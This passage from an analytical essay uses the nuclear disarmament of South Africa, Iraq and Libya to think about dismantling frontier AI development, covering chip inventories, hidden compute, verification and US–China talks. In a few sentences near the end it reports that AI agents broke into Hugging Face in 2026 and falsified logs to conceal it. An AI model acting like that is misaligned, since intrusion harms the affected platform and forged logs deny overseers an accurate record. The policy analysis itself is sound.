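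How hard it would have been for Libya to rebuild depended on whether Khan's network could still supply it. Even if Libya had recovered its bomb drawings and crated centrifuge parts, it would still have had no HEU for a bomb and lacked rotors for its main centrifuge order. Khan's network could have sold it new parts and retrained its staff. Making the centrifuges at home would have taken far longer. Iraq's Al Furat factory could have made about 600 a year, and at that rate Libya's order of 10,000 would have taken almost 17 years. Libya had no such factory, although it could have settled for a smaller enrichment plant that needed fewer centrifuges.

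Iraq could make much of its own equipment, so losing a supplier would have hurt it less. Its main problem was the lack of HEU and of any plant to produce it. The reactor fuel would have saved the most time at first, because Iraq's crash programme before the 1991 war had relied on it to skip enrichment. The enrichment plants mattered more over a longer period, because the fuel would have been enough for one bomb at most.

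Comparing Iraq's nuclear and missile programmes gives a rough idea of how much the demolition achieved. The government hoped to revive both, and inspections of both stopped in the same month, but it resumed banned work only on missiles, for which it had kept legal factories and engineers. Missiles are easier to build than nuclear weapons, which may explain some of the difference, but demolition probably explains a good part of it.

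South Africa had the HEU that Iraq and Libya lacked, along with experienced engineers and much of the machinery. The main obstacle to rebuilding was that its government did not want the bombs back, so the political decision to disarm has done more to keep the country disarmed than any of the physical steps. Closing the enrichment plants limited a new arsenal to roughly the size of the old one but did little to make the first new bomb harder to build.

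### How long rebuilding might have taken

In September 2011 Cliff and colleagues judged that the effort Libya would need to set up and run a weapons programme "would probably be monumental", because the country was short of money, industry and expertise. They also mentioned limited raw materials, although Libya still had its yellowcake. They did not estimate how many years it would take, and they warned that North Korea had built weapons with limited resources by diverting them from the rest of its economy.

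They did expect rearmament to take "perhaps a decade or more" for a hypothetical country that had secretly built an enrichment plant and ten bombs, then lost the bombs, its HEU and every nuclear facility. Iraq was in a similar position by the mid-1990s. It might have taken less time because its engineers had recent experience, or more because they had never finished a bomb. The 1996 British estimate for Iraq's missiles was much shorter, at two years without UN controls.

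South Africa could have rebuilt its programme the quickest. It would first have had to set up a workshop and remake the rest of the weapon, so the IAEA's figure of 7 to 10 days for shaping highly enriched uranium (HEU) metal did not apply. Several months to a year seems a reasonable guess for the 1990s, when the old gun barrels were in storage and many of the engineers still worked nearby.

Dismantlement protects other states only if rebuilding takes longer than detection and response together. Iraq's history gives two very different figures for the response. After inspectors photographed the magnet convoy in June 1991, pressure from the Security Council produced an admission within about two weeks. After inspectors left in December 1998, it took almost four years to get them back in. The first response came from governments that had just defeated Iraq in a war, and the second from a Council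 that could not agree on what to do. A cautious planner would use the longer figure, but even a response time of one year is enough to separate the cases:

- **South Africa** fails the test. IAEA surveillance should reveal missing uranium quickly, but a government that can build a bomb in less than a year would finish before others acted.
- **Iraq's nuclear programme** passes easily with inspectors in the country. Without them the margin shrinks. If other governments had taken four years to notice new work and another four to stop it, only two years of the decade would have remained.
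- **Iraq's missile programme** fails. It needed only two years, and Iraq spent almost four without inspectors.
- **Libya** probably passes, but its record is not reassuring. It returned to Khan's network in 1995 and had still not enriched any uranium eight years later. In all that time IAEA inspectors did not discover the work. The collapse of the network made a second attempt slower, and wider inspections made it easier to detect.

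These results depend heavily on how much physical work a state has to redo. Cliff and colleagues note that technicians at North Korea's Yongbyon site disabled equipment in a way meant to delay a restart by only about a year. That delay would not have protected anyone if a response took a year or more. Demolishing a plant and removing its product adds much more time, because the state must rebuild the plant and then run it long enough to replace the lost material.

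### Skills that disappear with people

Any estimate of how hard a programme would be to rebuild goes out of date, because the people who could do the work grow old. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that this could eventually make nuclear weapons hard to recreate. Physics textbooks will survive disarmament, but if design work stops and nobody trains successors, the designers' tacit knowledge will be lost when they die. A later government would have to recover it by trial and error, partly reinventing the weapons rather than simply copying them.

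*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article, summarises cases in which countries had excellent information about a bomb and still took years to copy it. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet designers took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though several British scientists had worked on the American bomb, and it ended up with a significantly different design.

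The Americans had underestimated the task too. Many physicists expected the hard part to be producing plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff.

These comparisons show that detailed information did not make copying quick, but they do not show how much of the delay came from missing skills. The Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, and that would have taken years however good its designers were.

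Ford (2024), a former American arms control official, argues the opposite in *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament*. He calls a second attempt "vastly easier" than the first, because everyone now knows that a bomb can be built and many people understand the basics. Knowing that a bomb works is valuable, since it removes the fear of spending a fortune on something impossible. But Soviet and British designers had that knowledge and still took longer than the Americans. Ford's argument is more convincing for a country that restarts its own programme after a few years, while it can still call back the original team.

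How much skill matters also depends on the type of bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude device reasonably quickly, and say South Africa did this to some extent. But South Africa needed eight or nine years to get from its demonstration device to a fully approved weapon.

Iraq is the best of the three cases for judging what happens when a team stops practising. MacKenzie and Spinardi describe Iraq as one of the most successful buyers of foreign nuclear equipment, but it still needed time to learn how to use what it had bought. Saddam wanted his specialists to keep their knowledge in their heads. Tacit knowledge is hard to preserve that way because people maintain it by doing the work, and the centrifuge engineers then had no programme to work on for 12 years.

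The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq's ability to rebuild its nuclear programme had declined since 1991, which fits MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument better than Ford's. This finding is not decisive, because sanctions and the demolition of plants would have had the same effect even if the engineers had forgotten nothing. The missile programme gives MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument some further support, because its engineers kept practising by designing legal rockets, and theirs was the programme that revived.

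By the same reasoning, South Africa has been losing much of its advantage. An engineer who was 30 when de Klerk decided to disarm is now 67. James Acton and George Perkovich, whom Cliff and colleagues quote, suggest that a former nuclear power keeps its head start while its last generation of designers and skilled workers is alive. After that, they think, building a bomb would be as hard for it as for any other country. South Africa would still have an advantage, though, because it has kept its HEU, which barely decays (uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years).

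Allowing a team to disperse also creates a risk that its members will help other weapons programmes. Kelley suspects that former South African bomb engineers helped the Khan network, while Cliff and colleagues state as fact that some of the scientists did. Participants at a 2024 Wilton Park conference wanted governments to find new work for weapons scientists, perhaps as disarmament inspectors, so that they would not sell what they knew. But the closer the new job is to the old one, the better it preserves their skills. A disarming government therefore has to balance the risk that its experts help someone else against the risk that they remain ready to work for a future government at home.

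### Why the programme easiest to rebuild caused the least fear

Cliff and colleagues divide their scale of irreversibility into five levels, each of which adds to the one before:

- **Level 1:** the state takes its warheads apart and stops producing uranium and plutonium for weapons.
- **Level 2:** it also destroys the bomb cores.
- **Level 3:** it also destroys all its HEU and separated plutonium, and lets inspectors monitor all its nuclear facilities.
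- **Level 4:** it also eliminates its enrichment plants and any reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used reactor fuel.
- **Level 5:** it also eliminates every other nuclear facility, including power reactors.

By the mid-1990s Iraq was close to level 5. It had no HEU and no enrichment plants, and the Security Council had banned almost all its other nuclear work. Libya reached roughly level 4 when its last HEU fuel left in 2009. South Africa melted down its bomb cores, accepted monitoring and closed its enrichment plants, but it kept its HEU, so it has never fully met the requirements of level 3.

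The ranking is the reverse of how much the three countries worried other governments. One reason is that the scale measures only technical obstacles. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) distinguishes a state's capacity to rearm from its intent. South Africa had a large capacity but its government showed no wish to use it, while Iraq's leader wanted to rearm with very little capacity left.

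The other reason is that fear of Iraq was only partly about rebuilding. Demolishing Iraq's plants could not show what had happened to its old weapons, whereas accounting for South Africa's uranium had largely settled that question there. A country that is far from building another bomb can still alarm its neighbours if they think it may have hidden one it already had.

That explains the paradox, but it also means that South Africa's disarmament depends on something that could change faster than a factory can be built. Pretorius (2024), in *Staying the course*, explains why the disarmament has lasted. She treats it as a process in which early decisions make later ones harder to reverse, which social scientists call path dependence. In her account, the timing and order of decisions, actions and announcements constrained the people who could have reversed the process at the start.

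De Klerk had the highly enriched uranium removed from South Africa's bombs before the safeguards agreement took effect, and he disclosed the programme a year before the election that brought the ANC to power. By then, any new government that wanted to rebuild the bombs would have had to break a treaty in full view of inspectors. South Africa later gained influence from its reputation as a country that had disarmed, which gave its leaders another reason not to rebuild.

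Pretorius also finds that this process has stopped short of the higher levels. South African policymakers regard disarmament as irreversible enough once the HEU is out of military use and under safeguards. She argues that they would give up the uranium, and the right to enrich more, only as part of a wider effort in which the nuclear-armed states took similar steps. However, path dependence is less useful for predicting the future than for explaining the past. South Africa has not faced a serious military threat since 1989, so nobody knows how well these commitments would hold if it did.

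Ritchie's study helps explain how intent can change. He describes a weapons programme as a system that holds together only while people keep funding it, training recruits, maintaining equipment and persuading politicians that the weapons matter. The system consists of materials, skills, institutions and the meanings people attach to the weapons. Dismantling it means breaking the links between these four parts, and the longer the links stay broken, the harder the system is to rebuild.

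In South Africa the institutions and the meanings attached to the weapons changed more than the materials. The bomb workshops turned to commercial work, and leaders came to see the country's disarmament record as an asset. In Iraq inspectors destroyed the materials, but Saddam still believed that chemical weapons had helped him survive two wars. Ritchie developed his approach mainly by studying the American weapons complex after the Cold War, and he calls the analysis speculative because no established nuclear power has yet disarmed. The South African and Iraqi cases suggest that it is useful to include meanings, as he does, since a purely technical account would have wrongly led observers to worry about South Africa rather than Iraq.

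The measures that make disarmament most irreversible are also expensive and need very intrusive inspection, as Mayhew and colleagues point out, so there is a trade-off between confidence and feasibility. Iraq came close to level 5 only because it had lost a war and the Security Council could impose terms. South Africa would have had to close the Koeberg power station to reach level 5, and it is hard to imagine any of its governments agreeing to that. Mayhew and colleagues add that disarmament has to be maintained long after the weapons and factories have gone, which includes keeping the international situation stable enough that governments do not want the weapons back.

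### Ford's objection to the word

Ford thinks the search for irreversibility is misguided. He argues that any country that has built nuclear weapons from scratch could do so again, so irreversible disarmament is a fiction and demanding it makes no sense. He accepts that rearmament varies in cost, difficulty and duration, but says the word "irreversibility" leaves no room for answers that depend on circumstances.

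This is a fair criticism of the word, but the researchers who use it mostly agree with him about the facts. Cliff and colleagues use a scale because every disarmament step can be reversed. Ritchie uses a distinction from a 2018 paper on disarmament verification between "total" irreversibility, which nobody can guarantee, and "adequate" irreversibility, which means raising the obstacles to reversal. The degree matters to other governments because they could do a great deal about a programme that needed ten years to rebuild, but almost nothing about one that needed ten days.

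One of Ford's own examples supports this reply. After the Cold War the United States cut its weapons industry so far that it can no longer produce significant numbers of additional warheads, and he describes reviving that industry as "difficult, slow, and expensive". The United States still has designers, laboratories and a large arsenal. If it finds expansion this hard, a country that has given up everything is unlikely to find rebuilding easy. Ford does not contradict himself, because he is writing here about large-scale production, which is much more demanding than making a single bomb. But the example shows that a government can lose a capability and may need years to recover it.

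Ford also argues that reversible disarmament can be useful. The United States kept a reserve of retired warheads in the 1990s, and he believes it would otherwise have reduced its deployed weapons much more slowly. The commitment problem is another reason to keep disarmament reversible, since a government that distrusts the promises it receives may disarm only if it can rearm later. But letting states keep the means to rearm makes other states less safe. Cliff and colleagues cite a US National Academy of Sciences warning that it could lead states to rush to rearm in a crisis, and would make cheating easier and harder to detect. Iraq, for example, used its legal missile industry as cover for banned work.

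Ford observes that lasting disarmament has usually followed major political change, such as the end of military rule in Argentina and Brazil and of apartheid in South Africa. He concludes that politics matters more than treaty provisions and verification. This fits South Africa well, but not Libya. Gaddafi ruled for more than seven years after giving up his nuclear programme without restarting it. He was hiding chemical weapons during the same period, so a sincere change of heart is not a convincing explanation. More likely, he could not easily have restarted the programme without its equipment and suppliers. Technical obstacles matter most in cases like this, where the same leader stays in power and other governments have good reason to doubt his intentions.

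## What the three cases imply for dismantling frontier AI development

No government has ever dismantled frontier AI development, so South Africa, Iraq and Libya can offer guidance only by comparison. The parts of AI development are similar enough to those of a weapons programme to compare. Developers train a model by running an enormous number of calculations on thousands of specialised chips that work together in a data centre. Training produces the model weights, a file of numbers, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. A few companies supply the chips, and a fairly small number of people know how to train the best models.

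### Chips, weights and people

AI chips are more like centrifuges than uranium, because they are machines that make the dangerous product and also do civil work. For a country that buys its chips abroad, Libya is the closest precedent. Inspectors could count the chips, pack them and ship them out, and the country could not replace them without a foreign seller. But much of Libya's equipment was still in its boxes and no Libyan business depended on it, whereas AI chips are running in data centres that companies and the public use every day.

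Chip suppliers are the AI counterpart of Khan's network, and they would be far easier to monitor. There are few of them, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and two or three firms dominate the special memory that AI chips need. These companies also trade openly, whereas Khan's network worked in secret with suppliers spread over 13 countries.

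The chip trade is also legal and profitable, and China is trying to end its dependence on foreign chips. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that Chinese firms were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips while they tried to develop their own. He thought they were probably many years behind. Removing chips works as it did in Libya only while a country depends on foreign suppliers. A country that can make good chips itself is in Iraq's position, and inspectors would also have to deal with its factories and engineers.

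Model weights resemble the bomb drawings that Libya handed over, in that nobody can be sure no other copies exist. The problem is worse with weights, because copying them takes almost no effort and leaves no physical trace for inspectors to find, unlike the uranium that swabs picked up on Libya's second-hand centrifuges. Weights are also the finished product, so a thief needs only chips to run them, whereas building a bomb from a stolen drawing still required HEU, a workshop and skilled staff.

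Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that developers had trained by mid-2025 on a scale the draft treaty would ban. They do not think governments could stop people from using the openly released ones, so they propose only to prevent further large-scale training. Dismantlement could therefore prevent new models much more reliably than it could eliminate existing ones.

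The closest precedent for training methods is the set of centrifuge designs that Mahdi Obeidi buried in his garden in Baghdad. Iraq would still have had to build a plant full of centrifuges to use those designs, whereas a better training method reduces the equipment a developer needs. Bomb design had a similar effect on a small scale, since a more efficient design might have halved the HEU in a South African bomb. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut the necessary computing by a factor of about seven. Researchers have also published many of their methods, so there is less to confiscate.

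Iraq is the best guide to what would happen to AI researchers, because its weapons specialists lost their work and stayed in the country. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. South Africa's bomb programme employed about 300 people at its peak, and inspectors could interview a group of that size. The researchers' tacit knowledge should fade during a long halt. But Iraq's missile engineers kept in practice by working on legal short-range rockets, and AI researchers could do the same with small models that an agreement still allowed.

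The three weapons programmes had no equivalent of an AI model that can do part of the work of AI research. Such a model stores some of the researchers' skill in its weights, where it does not fade, whereas a bomb designer's skill dies with him unless he has trained a successor. Scher and colleagues warn that once such models exist, controlling training is no longer enough, and inspectors would also have to check what people use the models for. This is a good reason to conclude an agreement early, and it makes AI expertise less likely to disappear by itself.

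### An invented chip account

Inspectors could draw up a material balance for chips, as the IAEA did for uranium in South Africa, by comparing the number made with the number they can find or prove destroyed. Suppose, purely for illustration, that manufacturers have made 10 million AI chips and that the records are accurate to 1 per cent. The inspectors could fail to account for 100,000 chips even if nobody had hidden any. That is half the 200,000 chips that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had in its Colossus cluster in March 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, April 2025).

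A hidden stock of that size would be dangerous. Scher and colleagues would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations (a one followed by 24 zeros). By their figures, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could reach that limit in less than three hours. A run a hundred times larger would take about 12 days.

Chips should be easier to count than uranium because they do not leak or stick to pipes, and they have serial numbers. Serial numbers helped UNSCOM account for almost all of Iraq's imported missiles. Random errors in the records would also partly cancel out. If the 10 million chips came in 20 equal batches, each with an independent random error of 1 per cent, the uncertainty would be about 22,000 chips rather than 100,000.

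Smuggling, however, may make an assumption of 1 per cent too optimistic until inspectors have traced the black market. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. In the invented account, the upper estimate would be a tenth of all the chips ever made. Smuggled chips appear in the manufacturer's production figures, so inspectors would know that they existed but not where they were.

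The missing chips would be easier to find if the owner kept them together. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 in one place would need 70 megawatts for the chips alone, as well as substations and cooling equipment that satellites can see. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 chips, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. An owner who split the stock among a thousand small sites would be hard to catch, but could not easily use all the chips for one large training run, which normally needs very fast connections between them. The draft would therefore ban research into training across scattered sites.

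### How a hidden stock changes with time

South Africa's HEU will be as useful in a century as it is today. A hidden stock of chips changes much faster, because better methods make each chip more useful while wear reduces the number that still work:

**useful size after t years = chips hidden × (yearly gain in efficiency × share of chips that survive each year)ᵗ**

Scher and colleagues use a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, so each year a developer needs a third as much computing to train an equally capable model. Their figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), which estimated that the computing needed halved about every eight months. Its plausible range of 5 to 14 months equals a yearly gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times. The table applies these rates to the 100,000 missing chips, with an invented failure rate of 20 per cent a year.

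| Yearly gain in efficiency | Useful size after three years, no failures | Useful size after three years, 20 per cent failing each year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 51,000 |
| 1.8 times | 580,000 | 300,000 |
| 3 times | 2.7 million | 1.4 million |
| 5.3 times | 15 million | 7.6 million |

Chip failures alone do not solve the problem while training methods keep improving. If methods become three times as efficient each year, two-thirds of the chips would have to fail every year just to keep the useful size of the stock constant. But if an agreement stopped progress in training methods, the stock would only shrink. At the invented failure rate, about 11,000 of the 100,000 chips would still work after ten years.

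To get these gains, a secret project would have to read about the new methods, steal them or invent them. The published estimates describe an open field in which thousands of researchers compete, so the gains under an agreement would probably be smaller, though nobody can say by how much.

Chips also become obsolete. Scher and colleagues say they typically last only a few years, and newer ones do more work for the same electricity. A hidden stock would fall behind if other countries kept producing better chips. Under an agreement that ends production, however, the old chips would remain the best available, so obsolescence would offer little protection. Wear would matter more, because the owner could not buy replacements.

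The same arithmetic applies to any limit on what people may own. The draft treaty would allow private owners to keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites. With a threefold gain each year, that limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year, and to less than one after three, to give the same protection. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but conclude that chip controls would not last without such restrictions, and this calculation supports their conclusion.

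### What researchers have proposed

Interest in nuclear models for AI agreements dates back to at least 2023. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was a draft moratorium on dangerous AI development that drew on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Baker asked how well nuclear inspections had worked and whether similar inspections could check AI training that used large numbers of specialised chips.

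His answer was cautiously optimistic. The strongest nuclear inspection systems had no known major failures, while weaker earlier ones had repeatedly missed undeclared sites, including Iraq's. He concluded that the foreseeable problems with AI would be no worse than those governments had managed with nuclear weapons, provided they prepared in two ways. They needed affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing their owners' secrets, and they needed to set up a limited inspection system early so that they could strengthen it quickly if the political will appeared.

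Baker found only a few known attempts to cheat the strongest nuclear verification systems, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because undiscovered violations would not be counted. His argument for starting early is stronger, since every strict system he studied developed from a weaker one.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and four co-authors, 2025) describes six layers of checks, some built into the chips, some outside them and some relying on people. The methods include sensors that measure a data centre's activity, taps on its network, repeating part of a declared calculation to check the result, and whistleblower programmes. Several independent checks should be harder to defeat than one. Inspectors in South Africa gained confidence in a similar way, by comparing records of feed, output and electricity.

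The MIRI draft is the most detailed plan for a halt. The group's reason for wanting one, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts it, is that a superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely lead to catastrophe. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and its main rules would be these:

- Governments would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
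- Within 120 days, every country would declare all groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and move them into monitored sites. It would update the register, including serial numbers where available, at least every 90 days.
- Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.
- Governments would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Inspectors would interview researchers and keep track of where they worked.

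The chips would stay and people could go on using existing models, so this would not be dismantlement in the sense that applies to Iraq. Each country would be in roughly the same position as South Africa, whose highly enriched uranium is under inspection but ready to use. A government that seized 100,000 monitored chips could run a training job a thousand times above the limit in about four months. Inspectors at the site would presumably notice on the first day, but the draft's dispute procedure allows five days just for an explanation, and sanctions would take much longer to have any effect.

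Other governments might be able to stop an AI project faster than they could stop a bomb programme, because a data centre cannot run without electricity. However, a government that decided to cheat would control its own power supply. The draft accepts that other countries might then have to intervene by force.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments scrapped the existing AI chips and the factories and suppliers behind them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided that the extra time was not clearly worth losing all the benefits of AI chips, and relied instead on strong inspection and governments' willingness to act. Iraq's history after 1998 makes that willingness look doubtful. Their estimate assumes that training methods do not improve.

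### How the three cases would shape an agreement

South Africa and Iraq both destroyed weapons before inspectors had seen them, and both then faced years of questions. An AI agreement should therefore begin with a declaration and a freeze on disposal. The MIRI draft handles this well by forbidding countries to destroy chips without supervision and counting even a broken chip as working until inspectors have certified its destruction. As soon as negotiations start, governments should also order chipmakers and data centres to keep their old sales and operating records, because the crucial plant logs in South Africa survived only by luck.

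Digital records are easier to forge than the Y-Plant's handwritten logs. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that almost 700 AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026 and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Inspectors should therefore compare a data centre's logs with evidence the centre's owner does not control, such as the electricity company's bills and the chipmaker's delivery notes.

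Recording the weights is more delicate, because a complete archive would preserve what the agreement was meant to eliminate. Inspectors could instead store a digital fingerprint of each file before its owner deleted it. They could then recognise the same file if it turned up later, although even a small change would produce a different fingerprint. If governments wanted to keep a copy for research, they could follow the arrangement for Libya's drawings, which went into secure national stores under IAEA seal.

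The next choice is between removing equipment and destroying it. Libya's centrifuges went to the United States, which had no use for them, but chips would give computing power to any country that received them. Neither the United States nor China would let the other take its chips, and few third countries would be acceptable to both, so destroying the chips in front of witnesses from both sides makes more sense. The two countries could adopt the rule the IAEA used in South Africa, which counted a part as destroyed only if restoring it would be no quicker or cheaper than making a new one. Inspectors should keep a few sample chips of each type, as they could have done with Iraq's centrifuge rotors.

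Monitoring would have to continue for as long as anyone could make new chips. Factories that produce processors for AI can also produce them for smartphones, so governments would want to keep them open. But a legal factory can hide banned work, as Iraq's missile plants showed. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles is a useful precedent, because it allowed inspectors to watch former missile factories for 13 years and to weigh lorries as they left.

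The Libyan case also suggests exchanging small steps, so that neither side loses much if the other stops. Libya gave up equipment in return for promises, which created the commitment problem. In an AI agreement, the United States and China could each destroy chips, so neither would have to trust a promise that the other could withdraw the next day.

Agreeing on equal steps would still be difficult. Suppose one country has 6 million chips and the other has 2 million (again, invented figures). If each destroys a million per round, the smaller country has none left after two rounds, while the larger still has 4 million. If each destroys a quarter of its original stock per round, both reach zero together, but the larger country gives up three times as many chips each time.

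Hidden chips also become more important as declared stocks shrink. At the start, 100,000 hidden chips would add little to either country's strength, but after the last round they could be the most powerful cluster in the world. The early steps could therefore go ahead with imperfect records, but the final ones should wait until both sides are confident the declarations are complete.

### Objections to the nuclear comparison

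Governments gave up little income when they closed their bomb programmes. South Africa's had cost about 200 million dollars over ten years and earned nothing. AI chips, by contrast, are among the most valuable equipment that companies own. Scher and colleagues put the mid-2025 price of 16 H100s at about 500,000 dollars, so the 10 million chips in the invented account would cost more than 300 billion dollars. Older chips would be cheaper, but that sum excludes the data centres and the business that companies would lose. Companies would press governments to limit any agreement or end it early. De Klerk did not face that pressure, because the state owned South Africa's bombs.

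South Africa's bombs belonged to the state, as did the programmes in Iraq and Libya. Companies own most AI chips and weights, so a government that signed an agreement would still have to pass laws, pay compensation and defend itself in court. These obstacles are manageable. Scher and colleagues point out that American law allows the government to take private property for public purposes if it compensates the owner, and that government inspectors already work permanently inside commercial nuclear power stations. Private companies in the United States have also had to follow the rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Companies would worry more about trade secrets, which is why Baker emphasises inspection methods that protect them.

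The political difference is harder to overcome. Iraq had lost a war, Libya wanted American sanctions lifted, and South Africa wanted to end its isolation. The United States and China are rivals of comparable strength, and either could veto a Security Council resolution against itself, so nobody could impose anything like Resolution 687 on them. The MIRI draft reflects this by requiring every member of its executive council to consent to a surprise inspection. The United States and China would be the first two members, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to rely on their own intelligence services as well. That would help, but UNSCOM's inspectors had the right to enter any site in Iraq without notice, and even they didn't find the centrifuge parts and documents buried in Obeidi's garden.

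The arms treaties between Washington and Moscow are a better guide to inspection between equals than these three cases. The two sides carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years of the 1991 agreement on long-range weapons. But that agreement still allowed each side 6,000 warheads, so a few hidden ones would not have changed the balance. An agreement to end frontier AI development would allow none, so even a small amount of hidden development could matter.

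Another objection is that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous AI, whereas the IAEA can plan around 25 kilograms of uranium-235 because physicists know roughly how much a bomb needs. Scher and colleagues admit this and, to be safe, set their limit slightly below the scale of leading models in 2025. Their agreement would also have to achieve more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty has. Four countries acquired nuclear weapons outside that treaty or after leaving it, and MIRI believes that even one superintelligence would be too many. Readers who think that danger unlikely will find the proposed controls excessive.

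Scher and colleagues say that precedents show such measures are feasible but do not guarantee that they would work for AI. That seems the right way to use the three cases. They are most informative about counting equipment, keeping records and questioning staff, where the practical problems are similar to those for AI. They provide much less evidence about whether two great powers would agree to disarm or keep to the agreement.

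### Pauses and talks in 2026

AI companies stopped some of their work in 2026, but none dismantled anything. In August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Its *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In late September, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI again paused training of its latest models and promised to resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards.

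A pause of this kind leaves the chips, weights, methods and staff in place, so rebuilding would take almost no time. It does not reach the equivalent of level 1 on Cliff and colleagues' scale of irreversibility. The company decides for itself when to stop and restart. A pause can still be useful for fixing a specific fault, and companies can begin one within hours, whereas Libya needed three months to pack its equipment. But it gives competitors no lasting assurance. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that even if the whole United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

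The United States and China have started to talk about AI, though not about dismantlement. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue, which would meet again by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. In the statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Washington called the subject "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, while Beijing kept to "AI".

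Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models and set up the incident channel, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards Trump announced that he and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details of what these would be or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent added that both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military decision that used AI. The written statements from the talks don't mention this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, which also reports that Trump still opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology.

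The rivalry continued that week. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Trump told reporters that he would accept selling China no chips at all, but that the Chinese would then make their own. If he is right, the restrictions may slow China's AI development now but make its chip industry harder to control later.

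Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. In the conference version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), published in July, Scher and colleagues still wrote that the political will for their agreement did not exist. Their plan can start gradually, with joint declarations, then secure channels between officials, and only later limits on training. The incident channel fits that early stage. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that even this would first require both governments to make their AI companies report serious incidents, and then to agree on which were serious enough to pass on.
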